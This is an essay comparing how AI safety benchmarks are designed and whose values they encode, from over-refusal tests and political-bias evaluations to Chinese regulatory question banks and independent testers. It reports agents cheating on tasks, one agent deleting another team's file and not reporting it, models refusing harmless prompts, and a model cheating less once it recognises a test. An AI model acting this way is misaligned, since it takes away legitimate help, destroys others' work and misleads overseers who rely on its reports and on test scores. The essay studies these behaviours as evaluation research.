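Designers begin with a list of hazards, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and write prompts for each one. A prompt may be a single question or, for an agent, a whole scenario with files and tools. They then write a rule that defines failure, and a person or another model uses it to mark the results. Designers can disagree at every step. One team may list insults to religion as a hazard while another treats them as free speech. Two teams that both worry about burglary may disagree about whether a general explanation of how locks work counts as a failure.

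A model can fail by helping with requests it should refuse or by refusing requests it should help with. To test for both errors, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless prompts for *XSTest* that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program), and 200 similar prompts that a model should refuse. Cui and colleagues (2024) tested more than 20 models in *OR-Bench* and found that those that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too.

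The mix of prompts therefore affects which model looks best. Suppose a cautious model refuses 99% of harmful requests but also 20% of harmless ones, while a bolder model refuses 90% and 2%. If a share s of the prompts is harmful, the cautious model behaves correctly more often when

0.99s + 0.80(1 − s) > 0.90s + 0.98(1 − s)

which means when s is above two-thirds. If every prompt is harmful, the cautious model wins by 99% to 90%. On an even mix it loses by 89.5% to 94%.

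Few users ask for help with a crime, so a test that copied real conversations would favour a model that rarely refuses. Such a test would treat every mistake as equally bad, even though helping one person make nerve gas could do more harm than refusing thousands of harmless questions. Somebody has to decide how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent a disaster. A designer who collects prompts and averages the results has made that decision, perhaps without noticing.

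### Two companies' tests of political bias

Developers often write the safety tests for their own models. In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of whether models treat political views fairly.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics taken from the main American parties' platforms and from cultural disputes. Each topic has five prompts: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal, and emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 marked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5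 models than in earlier ones.

Charged liberal prompts made the models' answers less balanced than charged conservative prompts did. The difference could come from the models or the prompts. In OpenAI's example on immigration, the liberal user calls border policy racist and mentions dying children, while the conservative user describes an invasion and wants to send in the military. It is hard to say whether the two prompts are equally provocative.

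Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of matched requests, such as one to defend the Democrats' healthcare policy and another to defend the Republicans'. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the designers built the set by combining topics with common tasks. The set covers 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked whether the two answers in a pair were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the model being tested had refused.

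Anthropic treated equal helpfulness, which it calls even-handedness, as the main measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The order would have been different if the main measure had been how often a model acknowledged the other side. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, more than any other model, and Llama 4 did so in 31%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

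Anthropic and OpenAI also have different ideas of fairness. A model might tell liberals that conservatives are ruining the country and tell conservatives the same about liberals. It could do well on Anthropic's main measure because it treats both sides alike, but OpenAI would mark it down for amplifying the user's slant. Anthropic's grader also checks whether both answers offer evidence of similar strength, which is an odd standard when the facts favour one side, though Anthropic separately asks Claude to be accurate.

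Because Claude was grading Claude's answers, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as well. They agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

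A more serious problem is that Anthropic tested its own models with the standing instructions they get on its website, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic had recently updated its instructions to ask for much of the behaviour that the test rewards. It disclosed this and acknowledged that instructions can change the results appreciably, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the set-up.

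A blunter test in October 2026 gave a very different impression. The research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them to name one candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

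Both kinds of result could be accurate. A model may write equally good essays for each party and still favour one when a user forces it to choose. A teacher setting a debate exercise would care about the essays, and someone worried about AI swaying elections would care more about the forced choice. OpenAI's 2025 test also left out web search, so it couldn't detect a slant in the sources a model picks. In Convovo's test, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers.

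Anthropic's even-handedness test may no longer distinguish between its newest models. The company reported scores of 99% for three of them in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That machine-run site tested two Claude models on 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own, and a judge model from outside Anthropic rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm a score of 99%, but the results suggest that the high scores don't depend on Anthropic's prompts or on using Claude as the judge.

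Users sometimes judge bias differently from a benchmark's designers. Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought that popular models leaned left on contentious topics. A company could let users decide instead of designers by defining bias as whatever users on both sides perceive as bias, but an accurate answer that most people disliked would then count as biased.

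### China's question banks

Governments can also write standards. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks and describes three banks of test questions that a company offering a chatbot or similar service should build and update monthly.

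| Question bank | Minimum size | Subjects | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 17 risks to do with "socialist core values" and discrimination | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | China's political system, history, culture and beliefs, along with gender, age, health and others | At most 5% refused |

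The last row prevents a model from passing by refusing every question, since such a model would pass the first two tests but fail the third. The cautious model in the earlier example would also fail because it refuses 20% of harmless questions, and the bolder one would fail because it refuses only 90% of harmful ones. Here the officials have stated openly how they balance refusing harmless questions against answering harmful ones.

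They have been just as open about their values. The first risks on the list are inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. The general bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the table's second row, but only 20 on each of the other 14, such as violating privacy or giving unreliable medical information. These minimums total 1,130 questions, so a company can choose the subjects of the other 870.

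The refusal test requires a model to answer most questions about China's political system and history, but it checks only whether the model answers. The general test penalises answers that harm the national image, so an accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 could count as a failure. A company's safest course is therefore to train a model to discuss these subjects in officially acceptable terms.

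The standard is recommended, not mandatory, as Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, notes. But according to its introduction, one of its purposes is to support the government's registration of AI services, so a company that needs to register has good reason to follow it. The listed drafters include Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no group that represents users. In practice, officials define the hazards, and each company writes the questions it will be tested on.

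### A neutrality rule without a test

The United States government has set a political standard for language models but no test of whether they meet it. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. In guidance that December, the White House budget office asked vendors mainly for documents about their models and a way for users to report bad answers.

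This leaves companies much freer than China's standard does, and it covers only what the government buys. But a vendor can't tell beforehand which answers an official will consider neutral. Naming one side's ideas as the example of dogma also suggests that officials may look harder for bias toward that side. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its even-handedness test while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". When a government demands neutrality without defining it, companies have to define it themselves, and they will prefer a definition that their models meet.

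### Industry bodies and outside testers

Writing a test jointly with competitors makes it harder for any one company to choose items that suit its own model. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, released a test called AILuminate in December 2024. It covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, defamation and unqualified medical advice. It has 12,000 secret prompts for official grades and another 12,000 for practice, and a group of specially trained models marks the answers.

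Most grades in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) are relative to a reference system based on open models that were already fairly safe. A system is "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference, and "Poor" if it gives more than 3 times as many. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts (fewer than 12 out of 12,000), and no system met it at launch.

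Relative grades are practical because nobody has shown how many unsafe answers are acceptable. But "Good" then means about as safe as certain other models, and a buyer could easily think it means safe enough. The test also includes only hazardous prompts, so a system that refused every request would earn "Excellent".

Companies in a consortium also share an interest in a standard that most of them can pass, while an independent tester, at least in principle, does not. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results on 17 benchmarks, in December 2026. Gray Swan's researchers write the items and keep them private so that developers can't train on them. The company pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat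 Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

One of the benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It averages results across 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 was 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the models that cheated least is uncertain, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is too large to be due to chance.

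Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was still using and never reported the deletion. Most people would call this bad conduct, but some would call it carelessness, and an agent that checked with every team before deleting anything might annoy the people it works for. Because the items are private, outsiders can't see how many of the 25 scenarios depend on judgements like this.

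Another tester, who chose different scenarios, got different results for the same models. Gray Swan scored Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 equally, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and Fable's cheating came mostly from two scenarios.

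Even within Gray Swan's tracker, the models' ranking changed with the hazard being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon were the hardest to fool with malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeded was 2.3% for Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

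Choosing how many attempts to count is also a decision about what matters. Gray Swan's headline figure for chemical weapons is the chance that a single attack gets past a model's safeguards, which was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had that chance independently, someone who tried 50 times would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but a tester who worries about determined attackers should also report the success rate over repeated attempts.

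Better engineering can settle some disputes about marking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a benchmark whose tasks contain planted opportunities to cheat, so software can detect when an agent takes one. This avoids the need for a human or model judge, but the designer still decides which shortcuts to plant and count as cheating. Cheating can also distort capability scores, because a model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the British government's testers found cheating in all their capability evaluations.

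### Questions from the public

The people a model might harm can also write the test. For *WinoQueer* (2023), Virginia Felkner and colleagues surveyed LGBTQ+ people about the stereotypes and insults that had hurt them, and turned the answers into more than 45,000 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether they describe a queer person or a straight one. A model counts as biased if it generally assigns a higher probability to the stereotype when the sentence is about the queer person. Most of the models tested were biased by this measure.

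The respondents knew which remarks hurt, while outsiders might have guessed wrong. The researchers later tried to save effort on a similar test about antisemitism by replacing the Jewish respondents with a language model. *GPT is Not an Annotator* (2024) reports that the model's output had serious quality problems. Still, survey respondents don't speak for everyone in their community, and the researchers decided how to turn their answers into test items.

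Few of these projects check whether their tests rank models differently from standard tests. The best evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to write their own prompts for 21 models and judge the answers. The participants were a broader group than Chatbot Arena's mostly English-speaking voters, though their conversations, often about values or controversial subjects, were still in English. Some models ranked several places higher or lower with participants from one region than they did overall.

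The PRISM result supports the idea that different communities would choose different models. But it doesn't show how much of the difference came from their values, because people in different regions also raised different topics, and some regions had few participants. PRISM also measured which answers people liked, not which were safe.

Users' complaints are an easier source of benchmark items. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model classified 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and only 6.0% as reward hacking, the usual term for the kind of cheating Gray Swan tests. Users therefore seem to worry more about agents that do too much than about agents that cheat. However, the labels overlap, and Gray Swan's agent that deleted another team's file could fit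 all three. The reports are also unverified and come from websites such as GitHub, where programmers are overrepresented.

### Whether a benchmark can show that a model is ethical

The philosopher Travis LaCroix and the computer scientist Alexandra Sasha Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) that a real benchmark for ethics is impossible, whoever decides what counts as good conduct. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare a model's answers with, but philosophers disagree about which moral claims are true, and even about whether any are.

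Designers often avoid deciding what counts as good conduct by asking people what they think. In the Moral Machine experiment, for example, millions of people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A model that matched their answers would agree with the people who took part, but it might not be ethical, because a majority can be wrong about morality. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about values than ethics, because designers then have to say whose values they mean.

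This objection is convincing against a label like "ethical AI" but weaker against most safety tests. People who disagree about the foundations of morality mostly agree that a model shouldn't help someone poison a reservoir, so designers can test for that without resolving that disagreement.

A test can also find faults in a model, even though passing 12,000 prompts doesn't prove that the model is good. If a model gives a child instructions for self-harm, that one example is enough to show that something is wrong. This argument is weakest for items on which thoughtful people disagree, such as whether a model should joke about religion. For those, LaCroix and Luccioni's advice is right, and the score should be reported with the name of whoever set the standard.

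### Safety scores that rise with ability

A safety score may also measure general capability, which has little to do with anyone's norms. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave dozens of models a capability score, based on the main factor in their results on ordinary benchmarks, and found that it correlated highly with scores on many safety benchmarks. More capable models did better on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

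The correlations were low or negative for some other tests, including tests of whether models resist harmful requests and whether they tell users what they want to hear. More capable models did worse on a test that treats knowledge useful for making weapons as a danger. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to concentrate on what doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable.

That is sensible advice for choosing research projects, but a benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful to the public. A model that gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses is safer, even if it improved only because it knows more. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test measures safety, since a badly made test could correlate with nothing.

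Later results make it hard to treat safety as a single quality, whether or not it rises with ability. Desai found that model rankings from benchmarks labelled as safety tests often matched only weakly. In Gray Swan's results, different models led on cheating and on hidden instructions, and the Chinese standard puts concerns as different as obscenity, trade secrets and subversion in one list. When designers average such things into a single safety score, the weights they choose largely determine what "safe" means.

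Models can also score better by recognising that they are being tested. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task built to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a few days' work on one scenario. If the pattern is common, a newer model could earn a better safety score partly because it is better at recognising tests, and this capability would be mistaken for good conduct, as Ren and colleagues feared.

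### Experts, laws, votes and rival standards

Experts have the strongest claim to decide where a hazard is technical. A chemist knows which step in making a nerve agent is hard to find in a library, and a public vote on that would be useless. But the chemist has no special authority on how much inconvenience chemistry students should accept to make misuse harder. Lupia's complaint about political scientists applies here, because people who spend their careers studying one danger may expect everyone else to give it the same weight.

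Laws have the advantage that anyone can read them, and in a democracy voters can change them. They also spare a company from inventing its own morality. But the law permits plenty of conduct that a good test should penalise, such as flattering a user who is making a terrible decision. Official standards also change with the people in power, so a model could pass one year and fail the next with the same answer. In 2025, for example, new school textbooks in Bangladesh credited Ziaur Rahman with declaring the country's independence in 1971, where earlier editions had credited Sheikh Mujibur Rahman.

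A more democratic method is to ask a representative group of people. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on them. Only about half of the public's ideas overlapped with the rules Anthropic had written for its own model, so asking the public changed the rules. The model trained on the public's rules was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias on a standard test.

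The researchers still chose the participants and decided which proposals to merge or drop. Voting also lets a majority decide how a model should treat a minority, which is the situation *WinoQueer* was meant to guard against, and it is slow compared with the pace of model releases. Companies usually offer consultation instead, such as the feedback sessions with civil society groups across the political spectrum that OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions. Participants in such sessions can advise OpenAI, which makes the final decision. Engler and Danaé Metaxa (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* for continuous monitoring so that policymakers and the public can have a say in how AI affects politics. Through monitoring, people would at least learn when there was something to object to.

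A tester could also mark the same answers by several standards. The cautious and bolder models could each get one score from a poison-control centre and another from a chemistry teachers' association, and buyers could use whichever suited them. This works for political and cultural questions, on which a school in Dhaka and a school in Texas may reasonably want different behaviour. But it costs more, and companies would advertise the standard on which they did best. It also fails for the worst hazards, because if a model gives out a weapon recipe under one country's standard, people in every other country can get it too.
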